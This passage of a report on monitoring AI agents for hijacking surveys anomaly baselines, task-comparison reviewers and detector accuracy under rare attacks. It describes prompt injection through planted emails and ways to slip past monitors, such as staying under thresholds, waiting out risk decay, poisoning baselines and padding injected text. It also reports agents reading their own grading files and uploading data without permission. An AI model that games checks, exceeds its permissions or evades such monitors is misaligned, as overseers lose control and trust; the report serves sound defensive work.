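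The length of the learning period matters too. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested detectors in a simulation of a very large technology company and gave them 12 hours to learn. That may be enough for a server that does the same thing all day. A detector monitoring a sales assistant would need at least three months, or it would treat most of the assistant's activity at the first quarter-end as new.

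### Volume: far more than usual

A volume test compares a count, such as the number of contract records read in a day, with the usual count. The common measure is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's count, μ is the average of past counts, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they normally vary. Suppose the assistant reads 60 records on an average day, with a standard deviation of 15. If it reads 150 today, z = (150 − 60) / 15 = 6, and a detector that alerts above 3 will flag the activity. If an attacker gets the assistant to read 20 extra records on an average day, z is only about 1.3 and the detector doesn't alert.

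The false alarm rate for a threshold of 3 depends on how the counts are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, about one normal day a year will be more than three standard deviations from the average. Denning used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution and allows at most 1/*k*² of values to be *k* or more standard deviations away. With *k* = 3, that could be as many as one day in nine. Office work comes in bursts, so the real rate is probably between the two.

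A single count for the whole account can also hide a theft. If a backup job reads millions of rows every night, a thief who copies one small table barely changes the total. Canale's detectors missed bulk thefts that appeared in only one log until Canale added a separate baseline for each combination of identity, table and hour. The detectors then found 29 of 39.

### Sequence: an unlikely next action

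An attacker can keep to the agent's usual resources and volume and still make it do things in an unusual order. A detector can measure this by counting what normally comes next. Suppose the assistant's log contains 1,000 cases in which it searched contracts and then looked up a customer's contact details. It wrote a draft next in 940 of them, searched contracts again in 57, and searched discounts in 3. The estimated probability of a discount search at this point is 0.3%, so a detector that flags anything below 1% would raise an alert if one occurred.

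Canale's sequence detector predicts each event from the two before it. It uses the order of events but not their timing, so a week's pause between two steps doesn't change its predictions.

Plain counting has trouble with agents because they can often do the same job in several orders. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TRACEAEGIS*, designed a detector to cope with this. Their main example is a hospital agent that reads a patient's symptoms and recommends departments. A patient with a sore ankle and low mood needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and it doesn't matter which the agent consults first. TraceAegis handles this in five steps:

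1. A gateway between the agent and its tools records each tool call, with its inputs, the reply and its place in the order. The detector doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.
2. From past normal runs, the detector assigns each tool to a level. Tools on one level lead to tools on the next, and tools on the same level can swap places. Reading the symptoms is on a higher level than consulting a department, and all the departments share a level.
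3. It splits each run into short units. A run that goes through symptoms, analysis, orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units, each ending in one department.
4. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred, for example that knee pain or arm pain led to orthopaedics.
5. When a new run arrives, the detector first checks whether its units have occurred before. If they have, it checks whether the conditions fit.

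An agent that consults a department before it has read the symptoms fails the first check. An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check, because its steps are in the normal order, but fails the second. Liu and colleagues also tried the detector on a working agent at a technology company, where testers had hidden instructions in a configuration file. The agent normally finished by testing code and then writing a report. The hidden instructions reversed these two steps, and TraceAegis detected the change even though the agent always used both tools.

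The second check requires much more data than the first. A log of tool names is enough to check the order, but checking the conditions requires storing the inputs and replies, which at a hospital would include patients' symptoms. A firm that checks the conditions therefore has a new store of confidential data to protect.

### Task comparison: does this action serve the request?

The remaining method compares the agent's actions with the user's request, so it doesn't need a history of the agent's behaviour. Ana asked the agent to send reminders to customers in Lyon. A reviewer who saw her request next to a search for other customers' discounts could question the search even on the agent's first day.

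Meta's AlignmentCheck automates such a review. The company released it in 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of safeguards for agents. For Ana's session, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent program gives a second language model Ana's original request and a record of the agent's reasoning and actions so far.
2. The second model, guided by a prompt with worked examples, judges whether the agent is still pursuing Ana's goal or has taken up another one.
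3. If it finds a departure, the agent program can stop the agent before it takes the next action.

The reviewer needs the user's original request, but some agents don't have a specific one. An overnight agent with the standing instruction "keep the customer records up to date" could do almost anything in the customer database without clearly departing from its task. Ana's case isn't entirely clear either, since a reviewing model might classify discounts as useful background for a contract reminder.

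*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model used as the reviewer can give inconsistent answers, miss details, and be misled by hostile text in the tool replies it reads. An attacker whose email hijacks the assistant might therefore also include an instruction for the reviewer.

### What each method has to observe

The methods need different records, and many firms collect only some of them:

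| Method | What the detector must observe | Result for the discount search |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Sign-ins (for new systems) or access logs (for new tables) | Alert only if the list goes down to tables |
| Volume | Counts of sign-ins, calls or records | No alert, because one search adds little |
| Sequence | Tool names in order | Alert if discounts rarely follow a contract search |
| Sequence with conditions | Tool names, inputs and replies | Alert if the inputs don't fit past discount searches |
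| Task comparison | The original request and the agent's actions | Alert if the reviewer finds no need for discounts |

The agent's own record of its actions can also be incomplete. Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent running a helper script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them. The agent's record contains only the command that started the script, not the files the script read or the address it sent the keys to. Some model providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, so the record contains the agent's actions without the reasoning behind them.

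AgentSpy therefore observes the agent from outside. It runs the agent in an isolated environment and records every program the agent or its scripts start, every file they open and every host they contact. These records include the helper script's actions, but the method suits an agent that works on a computer better than one that works through other companies' services. For Ana's assistant, it would record a connection to the customer database but not necessarily what the assistant searched for.

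### Adding up weak signals

A single unusual step is rarely enough to justify waking an analyst, so many systems combine signals into a risk score for each identity. Canale's version gives each signal a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and updates the risk *r* as follows:

new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

The weight *w* depends on the signal's score *s* and on *f*, how many times a day its rule fires. In the variant Canale recommends, *w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10), so a signal whose rule fires ten times a day counts for half as much as one with the same score whose rule almost never fires.

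Suppose the assistant opens a new table. The signal scores 0.8, but its rule fires ten times a day, so its weight is 0.4 and the risk rises from 0 to 0.4. If an unlikely sequence with a weight of 0.5 follows immediately, the risk becomes 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the level at which Canale's system raises an alert. The risk also halves every six hours. If the second signal arrives six hours after the first, the risk has already fallen to 0.2 and rises only to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so there is no alert. The decay helps an attacker who can wait, but without it every busy account would eventually reach the threshold.

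Another variant passes part of an identity's risk to the people, devices and services linked to it, which helps detect attacks that move between systems. It doesn't pass risk through anything with more than 150 links, because that would spread suspicion across the whole company. An agent that serves several hundred employees would probably exceed this limit, so the method could work less well for widely shared agents than for personal ones.

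### What Microsoft Entra looks for

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, whose login checks came up earlier, is a useful example of a product that firms already use to monitor agents. It establishes a baseline for each registered agent and then looks for departures from it. Microsoft lists six detections. One simply records that an administrator has confirmed a compromise, and another matches activity to attack patterns that Microsoft already knows. The other four would all miss the planted email in Ana's contract file:

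| Detection | What triggers it | The search for discounts | An attack that could trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets a resource it doesn't usually access | No alert: it uses the customer database every day | The email sends the agent to the payroll system |
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | No alert: its existing token still works | A thief's script keeps requesting new tokens |
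| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to access a resource it isn't authorised for | No alert: Ana may read discounts | A thief tries a stolen token on several systems |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for a user whose account is under suspicion | No alert: Ana's account is fine | An intruder in Ana's account uses her assistant |

The reason is mainly that Entra issues tokens and records sign-ins, so it can apply the novelty and volume methods to those events, but the discount search happens inside the database after the sign-in, with a token the assistant already has. Entra's detections are better suited to stolen tokens. In its description of failed access attempts, Microsoft mentions an attacker who replays an agent's token against an unauthorised resource.

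A policy that blocks agents with a high risk level can also block legitimate ones. A baseline separates usual from unusual behaviour, and a legitimate agent that starts a new project can look unusual. Microsoft recommends such a policy in its deployment guidance and says that "legitimate agents are unaffected", but its own report screen has a button for marking false positives.

The detections can also be slow. According to the documentation from May 2026, all six ran offline, meaning after the sign-in. Microsoft warns that offline detections can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for real-time ones. That might still be fast enough to catch a slow theft. At Cloudflare, an alert 48 hours after the thieves' first login would have arrived after the first broad query but about 61 hours before the main export. The same delay would have been too long in the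 ARTEX attack, which reached a store of passwords within five minutes.

Microsoft has since begun to add broader and faster monitoring. On 19 October 2026, it announced "dynamic agent risk", a score that changes as the agent works. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) lists its inputs as signals from identity, data, endpoints, cloud services, networks and the running agent. The score can trigger restrictions that tighten as it rises. It moved to preview, a trial stage before general release, on 17 November (Microsoft, 2026). Even a continuously updated score is only as current as its signals, so feeding an offline detection into it doesn't make the detection faster.

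The wider range of signals may matter more than the speed. Microsoft's tools for insider risk already monitor more than sign-ins. In May, Microsoft (2026) explained that they compare an agent's responses, data access and sharing with baselines and with indicators that the firm's policy defines. For agents on some platforms, Microsoft's management service also shows what the agent was asked, what it did and which tools it called. Task comparison requires these records, and a detector that had them might notice the discount search.

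### Are agents easier to profile than people?

There are good reasons to think that normal behaviour is easier to establish for an agent than for a person. Ana changes projects, covers for colleagues and logs in from hotels. Her assistant works all year with a short list of tools and may perform the same task hundreds of times a week, so the firm can quickly collect enough data for a baseline. The firm can also run an agent repeatedly on test tasks before it goes live, which it can't do with a new employee.

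Bühler and colleagues provide some evidence that a task leaves a recognisable pattern in an agent's behaviour, even when the agent's route varies between runs. They gave 77 tasks to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with three different models, and ran each task three times. They summarised each run by the commands, files and hosts it involved. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more similar to each other than sets that included a run of another task.

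The same experiment shows why a baseline will produce false alarms. Among the tasks that the agent completed successfully all three times, 18% involved activity unrelated to the task, and in 7% the agent read the files used to grade it, although no attacker was involved. Bühler and colleagues also cite a case disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission because its browser tool needed a web address to cite. A detector should flag that upload, and a firm would want to know about it, but an investigator would find no intruder.

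Agents also change in ways that people don't. When a supplier replaces the underlying model, every copy of the agent may start to plan differently at the same time, whereas a whole department rarely adopts new working methods overnight. A new tool adds actions that have no history, and a developer can alter the agent's habits by editing one line of its instructions. Canale tested detectors on a simulated company that went through a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday, and the better detectors continued to outperform the worse ones. This is mildly encouraging, but replacing an agent's model is a different kind of change from a reorganisation.

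How easily an agent's normal behaviour can be profiled depends on its job. The hospital agent in the TraceAegis experiments follows a set workflow and is probably easier to profile than any doctor. A general assistant that answers whatever 300 employees ask has a much less distinct normal pattern, and a separate baseline for each employee or type of task would help. For a coding agent that writes and runs new programs every day, simple prohibitions may work better than statistics. AgentSpy uses such rules, including one against reading private keys. They apply from the first run and don't depend on the agent's usual behaviour.

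### How an attack becomes part of the baseline

Because normal behaviour drifts, a baseline that never changes will produce more and more false alarms. The usual remedy is to retrain it on recent activity, but recent activity may include an attack.

Suppose the assistant reads an average of 60 records a day, with a standard deviation of 15, and the detector recalculates both numbers from the last 30 days. One day an attacker gets the assistant to read 960 records. The detector raises an alert, but a busy analyst dismisses it. The average is now (29 × 60 + 960) / 30 = 90, and the standard deviation is about 162. The alert threshold, three standard deviations above the average, rises from 105 records to almost 580. If the attacker returns the next week and takes 500 records, the detector raises no alert, because the z-score is about 2.5 instead of the 29 it would have been against the original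 baseline.

The other methods can also learn to treat an attack as normal. In a novelty test, a single unchallenged access can put a resource on the list of familiar ones. TraceAegis never removes a relation between tools once it has learned it. This keeps its model stable, but one malicious run among the training examples could make an attacker's sequence permanently acceptable. A mistake by an administrator can have a similar effect. Entra lets them either dismiss an agent's risk, after which the system continues to flag similar activity, or confirm the agent as safe, which tells the system to avoid flagging it. Confirming a hijacked agent as safe would make the next attack harder to notice.

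Yan and colleagues assume a short period without attacks in which their detector can learn the agent's normal behaviour, and most baselines depend on a similar assumption. If a developer installs a malicious plug-in on the agent's first day, the detector learns the plug-in's behaviour as normal.

A firm can reduce these risks by leaving suspicious days out of the training data until someone has reviewed them. It can also use statistics that one extreme day barely affects, such as the median, although these offer less protection against an attacker who takes slightly more each week. To guard against that, the firm could compare new activity with an old baseline as well as the current one. The old baseline will raise alerts whenever the agent has legitimately taken on new work, so someone has to know which changes the firm approved and when. Task comparison largely avoids the problem because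 it compares each action with the current request. But if the agent keeps notes between sessions and the reviewing model treats a planted note as part of the user's instructions, the model can end up checking actions against the attacker's goal too.

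## How accurate are detectors of hijacked agents?

A detector that flags the sales assistant's search for discounts is useful only if it doesn't also flag hundreds of harmless searches. Some detectors find more than 95% of hijacked agents in tests and raise few false alarms, but in most of those tests about half the sessions contained an attack. In a firm where attackers seldom succeed, the same detectors would probably raise far more false alarms than true ones.

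### How to measure a detector

Most of these detectors classify sessions, where a session is everything an agent does for one request. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of hijacked sessions that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of normal sessions that it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that come from hijacked sessions, so an analyst can use it to estimate how likely the next alert is to be genuine.

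A detector usually gives each session a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a detector that scores every hijacked session above every normal one has an AUROC of 1.

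Precision follows from the two rates and the share of sessions that attackers hijack. Suppose a firm runs *N* sessions and attackers hijack a share π of them. With a true-positive rate TPR and a false-positive rate FPR, the detector raises *N* × π × TPR true alerts and *N* × (1 − π) × FPR false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts removes *N*:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

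Suppose attackers hijack 10 of a firm's 10,000 sessions. A detector that catches 90% of hijackings raises 9 true alerts. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 normal sessions, it raises about 100 false alerts, so its precision is about 8% (9 true alerts out of 109). An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert would need about 18 hours to review them all.

Even if the detector caught all 10 hijackings, its precision would rise only to 9%. To make half the alerts genuine, the firm would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.09%.

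The same detector looks excellent or nearly useless depending on how common attacks are:

| Share of sessions hijacked | Precision with 90% recall and 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 2% | 65% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

The AUROC would be the same in every row, because it compares one hijacked session with one normal session, regardless of how many there are of each. A firm therefore can't tell much from a high AUROC about how many of the detector's alerts will be genuine.

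### Tool names or full content

Many firms record which tools an agent called but not what it sent to them or what came back. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much this missing content affects detection. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It includes 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which the attacker altered a tool's inputs, its outputs, or both.

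Zavrak trained detectors on 70% of the tasks, used another 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the rest. No task appeared in more than one group. Detectors that used only tool names, the size of each reply and a short code calculated from the inputs reached an AUROC of about 0.64. With the text of the inputs and replies, neural networks reached 0.89 to 0.92, and XGBoost, an older method that combines many decision trees, did best with 0.975.

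The tool names helped little because these attacks mostly changed the content of a call rather than the choice of tool. Tool names would probably help more against an attacker who makes the sales assistant use a tool it has never needed.

Splitting the sessions by task was essential. When Zavrak assigned sessions to training and testing at random, this inflated the AUROC of a detector without access to the text by about 26 points, from 0.640 to 0.898. The detector could learn which tools went with which task, then recognise the task in the test. For a detector with access to the text, the inflation was 10 points. A firm should be suspicious of any detector whose developers tested it on new sessions of tasks from its training data.

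Even XGBoost, which had the best result, would raise many false alarms. It caught 92.7% of attacked sessions but also flagged 7.1% of normal ones. If attackers hijacked one session in a thousand, about 1.3% of the sessions it flagged would be hijacked. It was also trained on far more attacks than a firm could expect to have. One of Zavrak's neural networks scored 0.80 when trained on a tenth of the labelled sessions, and 0.94 when trained on all of them.

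Small changes were especially hard to detect. In one test, a neural network caught 87% of attacks that altered both inputs and replies, but only 37% of the 57 that altered inputs alone. Replacing one file path with another, for example, leaves little to detect. Results were also worse on a second dataset, ATBench, where a typical session has only two or three tool calls. The best detector on ATBench scored 0.784, missed 39% of attacks and wrongly flagged 21% of normal sessions.

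The RAS-Eval scores may still be too high. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the normal ones came from eight, so a detector that reads the text might partly have learned to recognise that model's style. Zavrak found that tool names and sizes couldn't identify the model, but the text might. Testing only on that model's sessions would have avoided the problem, but the dataset had too few normal sessions from it.

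### Eleven evaluations, and what happens when attacks are rare

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations, including Zavrak's and the one for TraceAegis, the detector that learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls. Where a test set mixed normal sessions with attacks or other anomalies, the anomalies made up 16% to 86% of it. None of the evaluations varied this share. Six didn't test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one tested against attackers who adapt to the detector. The audit wasn't a systematic review and may have missed some work.

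Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests. Their first benchmark, AgentDrift, has 12,536 sessions that a language model generated for five areas of work, such as email and banking. Some are hard negatives, legitimate sessions that look suspicious. One detector uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to combine counts of each tool's use with ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of calls and the length of the replies. Abbasi and colleagues set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data.

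This detector had an AUROC of 0.879. On the test data, it caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of normal ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.076, so a team that audited 1,000 sessions would get 203 alerts, of which about 15 would be genuine. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate effect for intrusion detection in 2000.

The type of normal session matters about as much as the attack rate. Precision would be 0.117 if all the normal sessions were ordinary ones, and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives, which are legitimate sessions that resemble attacks. For example, the sales assistant might export a customer list for an auditor. A firm with many such tasks would get more false alarms than one whose agents only answer questions about opening hours.

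A more complex detector, which reads the sequence of tool calls, did better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 0.238. But it caught only 68% of the attacks, and about three in four of its alerts would be false.

The 2% attack rate is an assumption, because nobody has reliable figures for how often attackers hijack agents. Abbasi and colleagues studied rates from 1% to 10%, partly because they had too few test sessions to go lower. For an attack rate of 0.1%, they calculate that the logistic regression would have a precision of 0.004, meaning that one alert in 250 would be genuine.

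### When the agent gets new tools

Firms keep connecting their agents to new services. To see what this does to a detector, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names in AgentDrift's test sessions, so that the detectors treated those tools as unknown. They compared the two detectors above with a simpler one that uses the behavioural features but ignores the names of the tools:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known |
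|---|---|---|
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Tool counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The ranking reversed completely. The order changed when somewhere between a quarter and a half of the tool calls involved unknown tools, so a firm could have this problem long before it replaces all of its agent's tools.

The main cause was that the training data contained only known tools, so the sequence detector never learned how to handle its placeholder for an unknown tool. The logistic regression counted zero for every tool, a pattern that was also rare in its training data. It scored this pattern as slightly suspicious, which raised the scores of all sessions together. The logistic regression's false-positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and the sequence detector's rose from under 5% to 74%.

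The researchers found a simple partial remedy, which was to hide a random fifth of the tool names during training. The sequence detector then still reached 0.794 when none of the tools were known, and its false-positive rate stayed at 7% or less. It performed just as well as before when all the tools were known, so developers of such detectors have little reason not to use this method.

The reversal may be less severe outside AgentDrift, which has a separate set of tools for each area of work. In a similar experiment on recorded runs of real agents, Abbasi and colleagues did not consistently find the reversal between the two logistic regressions.

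### From one benchmark to another

A firm that buys a detector usually has to use it on agents that the detector's developers never saw. Abbasi and colleagues therefore trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that NIST used in its hijacking experiments. This time the test sessions were recordings of agents at work. Attackers had hijacked 2,294 of them, and the other 392 contained no attack.

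No detector did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same types of detector reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so detection is learnable in principle, but what these detectors learned from one benchmark did not help them on the other.

A deliberately crude detector that only counts words in the session helps explain this. It reached 0.999 on AgentDrift and 0.996 within AgentDojo. On AgentDrift, it had learned quirks of the text that the language model generated. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training sessions but under 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in almost every hijacked session and in no normal one. They also appeared in 95% of the sessions in which the attack failed, so a detector that relies on them can identify an attempted attack but not whether it succeeded.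 A real attacker could also avoid detection by using other words.

The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a compromise, so Abbasi and colleagues can't tell which difference caused the failure. They also tested only one direction, from synthetic sessions to recorded ones.

Detectors that screen text before an agent reads it have a similar problem. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen of them at thresholds that allowed 1% false positives. PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in a benchmark called BIPIA but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs. At its default setting, PIGuard also gave the harmless message "Password updated" the highest possible danger score.

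In Liu's results, a detector that its developers had trained on inputs resembling an agent's tool replies caught 82% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in a second agent benchmark, but only 38% in BIPIA. False-positive rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks. A firm can easily measure the false-positive rate on its own normal traffic, and the consistency between benchmarks suggests that this rate will stay reasonably stable when the traffic changes.

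### A reviewer that needed no training

AlignmentCheck, Meta's tool for comparing an agent's actions with the user's request, avoids some of these problems because it uses a general language model with a fixed prompt and needs no training on a particular benchmark. Abbasi and colleagues ran it on finished sessions, using two models, the open Llama 3.3 70B and the commercial Claude Sonnet 5.5. It had access to the agent's tool calls and their inputs, but not to the tools' replies, which contained the attacker's text.

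It ranked AgentDojo sessions far better than any detector trained on AgentDrift, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. But AlignmentCheck also has its own rule for raising an alert, which is to flag a session if any step looks wrong. With that rule, the results were less impressive:

| Model | Benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
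| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

On AgentDojo, Claude, the commercial model, cut false alarms by more than three quarters and missed only slightly more attacks. One alert in three would be genuine, which many security teams could probably accept. But the test included only 392 normal sessions, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.59. Some of the false alarms were cases where Claude refused to answer, which the rule counts as an alert. On AgentDrift, Claude did worse than Llama, perhaps because a Llama model had generated those sessions and they resembled Llama's own output.

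Meta's own figures are closer to the better result. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks in a private dataset with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. At a 2% attack rate, that would give a precision of about 0.40. Both sets of results could somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because outsiders can't check the private dataset and Meta may have refined the prompt with AgentDojo in mind.

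AlignmentCheck was also fairly good at distinguishing successful hijackings from failed ones. With Claude, it flagged only 6% of the sessions in which the agent had resisted an attack, and with Llama, 21%. A firm looking only for compromised agents would count those alerts as false, but they do show that someone is trying to hijack the agent.

### How the highest scores look when attacks are rare

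TraceAegis and several similar systems score much higher than the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained. Liu and colleagues report that in the hospital scenario, the best version of TraceAegis had 96.7% precision and caught 96.3% of abnormal runs. Their test contained equal numbers of normal and abnormal runs, so the false-positive rate works out to about 3.3%.

In *DriftNet*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) report even better results for a small neural network trained and tested on AgentDrift, their own dataset. The network caught 763 of 775 hijacked sessions and raised 14 false alarms on 947 others. It also labels every step, and in 98.7% of hijacked sessions it found exactly where the attacker's text had entered, which would save an investigator a lot of reading.

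The formula for precision puts these systems on the same scale:

| Detector | Attack share in its test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks | Precision at 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftNet | 45% | 98.5% | 1.5% | 58% | 6% |
| TraceAegis, hospital | 50% | 96.3% | 3.3% | 37% | 3% |
| Zavrak's XGBoost | 86% | 92.7% | 7.1% | 21% | 1% |
| Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression | 50% | 77.1% | 19.2% | 8% | 0.4% |

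DriftNet would be a useful detector at a 2% attack rate if it performed as well in a real firm, but this is doubtful. Its code is not public, so Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt the design. Their version had an AUROC of 0.998 on AgentDrift but scored only 0.48 on AgentDojo. When they left banking and its tools out of the training data, it caught only 35% of hijackings in banking sessions.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge a flaw in the AgentDrift benchmark. It generates several sessions around the same fictional user and company, and those sessions tend to fall into the same category, so guessing each company's most common category would be right 87% of the time. This shortcut may account for part of DriftNet's headline score, but it can't explain how DriftNet finds the individual step where an attack begins, so the network must have learned something more.

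DriftNet's errors also suggest that brief hijackings are harder to find than long ones. Eleven of its 12 misses were sessions in which the agent served the attacker for only a step or two, or only after a delay. A simpler detector that looked for suspicious words and outside recipients caught 90% of full hijackings but only 11% of those from which the agent soon recovered. In nine of DriftNet's misses, however, the text that supposedly hijacked the agent contained no readable instruction, so some of these may be mistakes in the benchmark.

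TraceAegis's accuracy depends heavily on the language model that writes its rules. With the small model Gemma 3, its precision in the hospital scenario fell to 72%, which implies that it flagged 36% of normal runs. In the test on a working agent at a technology company, it caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that the testers had created. That recall is encouraging, but the test couldn't measure false alarms because it included no normal runs.

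A detector can know a lot about security and still raise too many false alarms to be useful. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) describes a language model trained on about 81,000 security examples, an estimated 90% of them about attacks. The model answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly, but when given 15 harmless records of agents at work, it labeled ten malicious and the other five suspicious. One of the ten showed an agent querying a database, making a PDF and emailing it as a report, which the model mistook for data theft. The whole test used only 30 records, too few for precise rates, but the failure on normal work is hard to dismiss.

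### Old agents and attackers who don't adapt

The AgentDojo recordings come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-4o accounts for 81% of the hijacked sessions. Newer models resist prompt injection much better, so a smaller share of their sessions is hijacked. This lowers the detector's precision even if its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same. The attacks that still succeed may also be subtler than the five fixed phrases.

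Nearly all these tests use attacks that weren't designed to avoid the detector. Abbasi and colleagues tried one simple evasion. Several of their detectors had learned that replies in hijacked sessions tend to be short, which was probably another quirk of AgentDrift. They added 1,200 characters to the text that carried the attacker's instructions. The logistic regression's recall fell from 77% to 3%, and the sequence detector caught nothing. They didn't check whether an agent would still obey the longer text. But an attacker who writes an email can make it longer, and NIST's experiments showed that attacks work much better when adapted to a particular model.

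Zavrak's detectors, and all of those that Abbasi and colleagues tested, judged a session after it had finished, which also limits their benefit. Their recall is therefore the share of hijackings that a firm discovers afterwards, when the discounts may already be in the customer's inbox.

### Measurements from real use

Few published figures come from agents doing real work. Chennabasappa and Nikolaidis write that Meta uses LlamaFirewall, the package that includes AlignmentCheck, in its production systems. This suggests that the overhead is acceptable, but we can't infer from it how many attacks Meta catches.

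The best numbers are from Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code has an "auto mode" in which a second model approves or blocks actions before they happen. This second model, like AlignmentCheck in the tests above, sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' replies. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. A fast first check blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check of everything the first one blocked reduced this to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through. Together, the two checks missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

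The 0.4% rate of false blocks is far lower than the rates in the benchmark studies, but it applies to single actions. If errors were independent, a session of 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false block. A false block does little harm, because the agent gets a message explaining the refusal and usually finds another way. The same rate would be much harder to accept if every block sent an alert to an analyst. The 52 real cases involved an overeager agent, not a hijacked one, so they don't measure how many hijackings the system would catch.

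Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human reviewers. The company had 1,053 paid testers approve or reject the agent's actions during a coding session, and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests rejected only about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so the study may exaggerate the gap. Even so, rare attacks are a problem for human reviewers as well, because someone who has approved dozens of harmless requests will probably approve a dangerous one too.

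Outside tests gave auto mode mostly good results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks to slip past it. The system missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the extra safeguards, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked an action in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, and takes this as evidence that the system is useful. However, the figure doesn't distinguish correct blocks from mistaken ones.

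For alerts that people have to read, Canale proposes measuring the share of attacks a system finds before it exceeds a fixed number of false alarms a day, which is more practical than measuring precision. In Canale's simulated technology company, a set of simple rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the rules found 1%. The best complete system, which had a language model review some of the alerts, found 61% with about six false alarms a day, but only 17% of attacks of types that Canale hadn't used to tune it.

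It is risky to let language models review alerts without limits on their authority. When they decided alone, they dismissed 90% of the false alarms but also 31% to 44% of the attacks they saw. Canale's complete system therefore sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts.

Canale also tested several detectors on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, from a period when a team of testers attacked the network. The detectors found the testers' activity only once when limited to ten false alarms a day. The records predate AI agents, come from a single source, and lack the tables that link people to their devices and accounts. A firm that fully logs its agents' tool calls would have more data for detecting attacks, but would still have only a few analysts to read the alerts.

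## Which compromises does each kind of monitoring catch or miss?

A thief who copies the sales assistant's token can reach much the same data as a customer who plants an email in Ana's contract file. Checks on identity and context often catch the thief but miss the customer, so the firm needs another way to detect the second attack.

Behaviour-based detection also has more than one set of strengths. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, separates detectors that look for signals in an agent's execution from those that judge its actions in context, since some behaviour is abnormal only in light of the task. With that division, the four routes to an agent's permissions compare like this:

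| Route | Checks on identity and context | Baselines of activity | Comparison with the assigned task |
|---|---|---|---|
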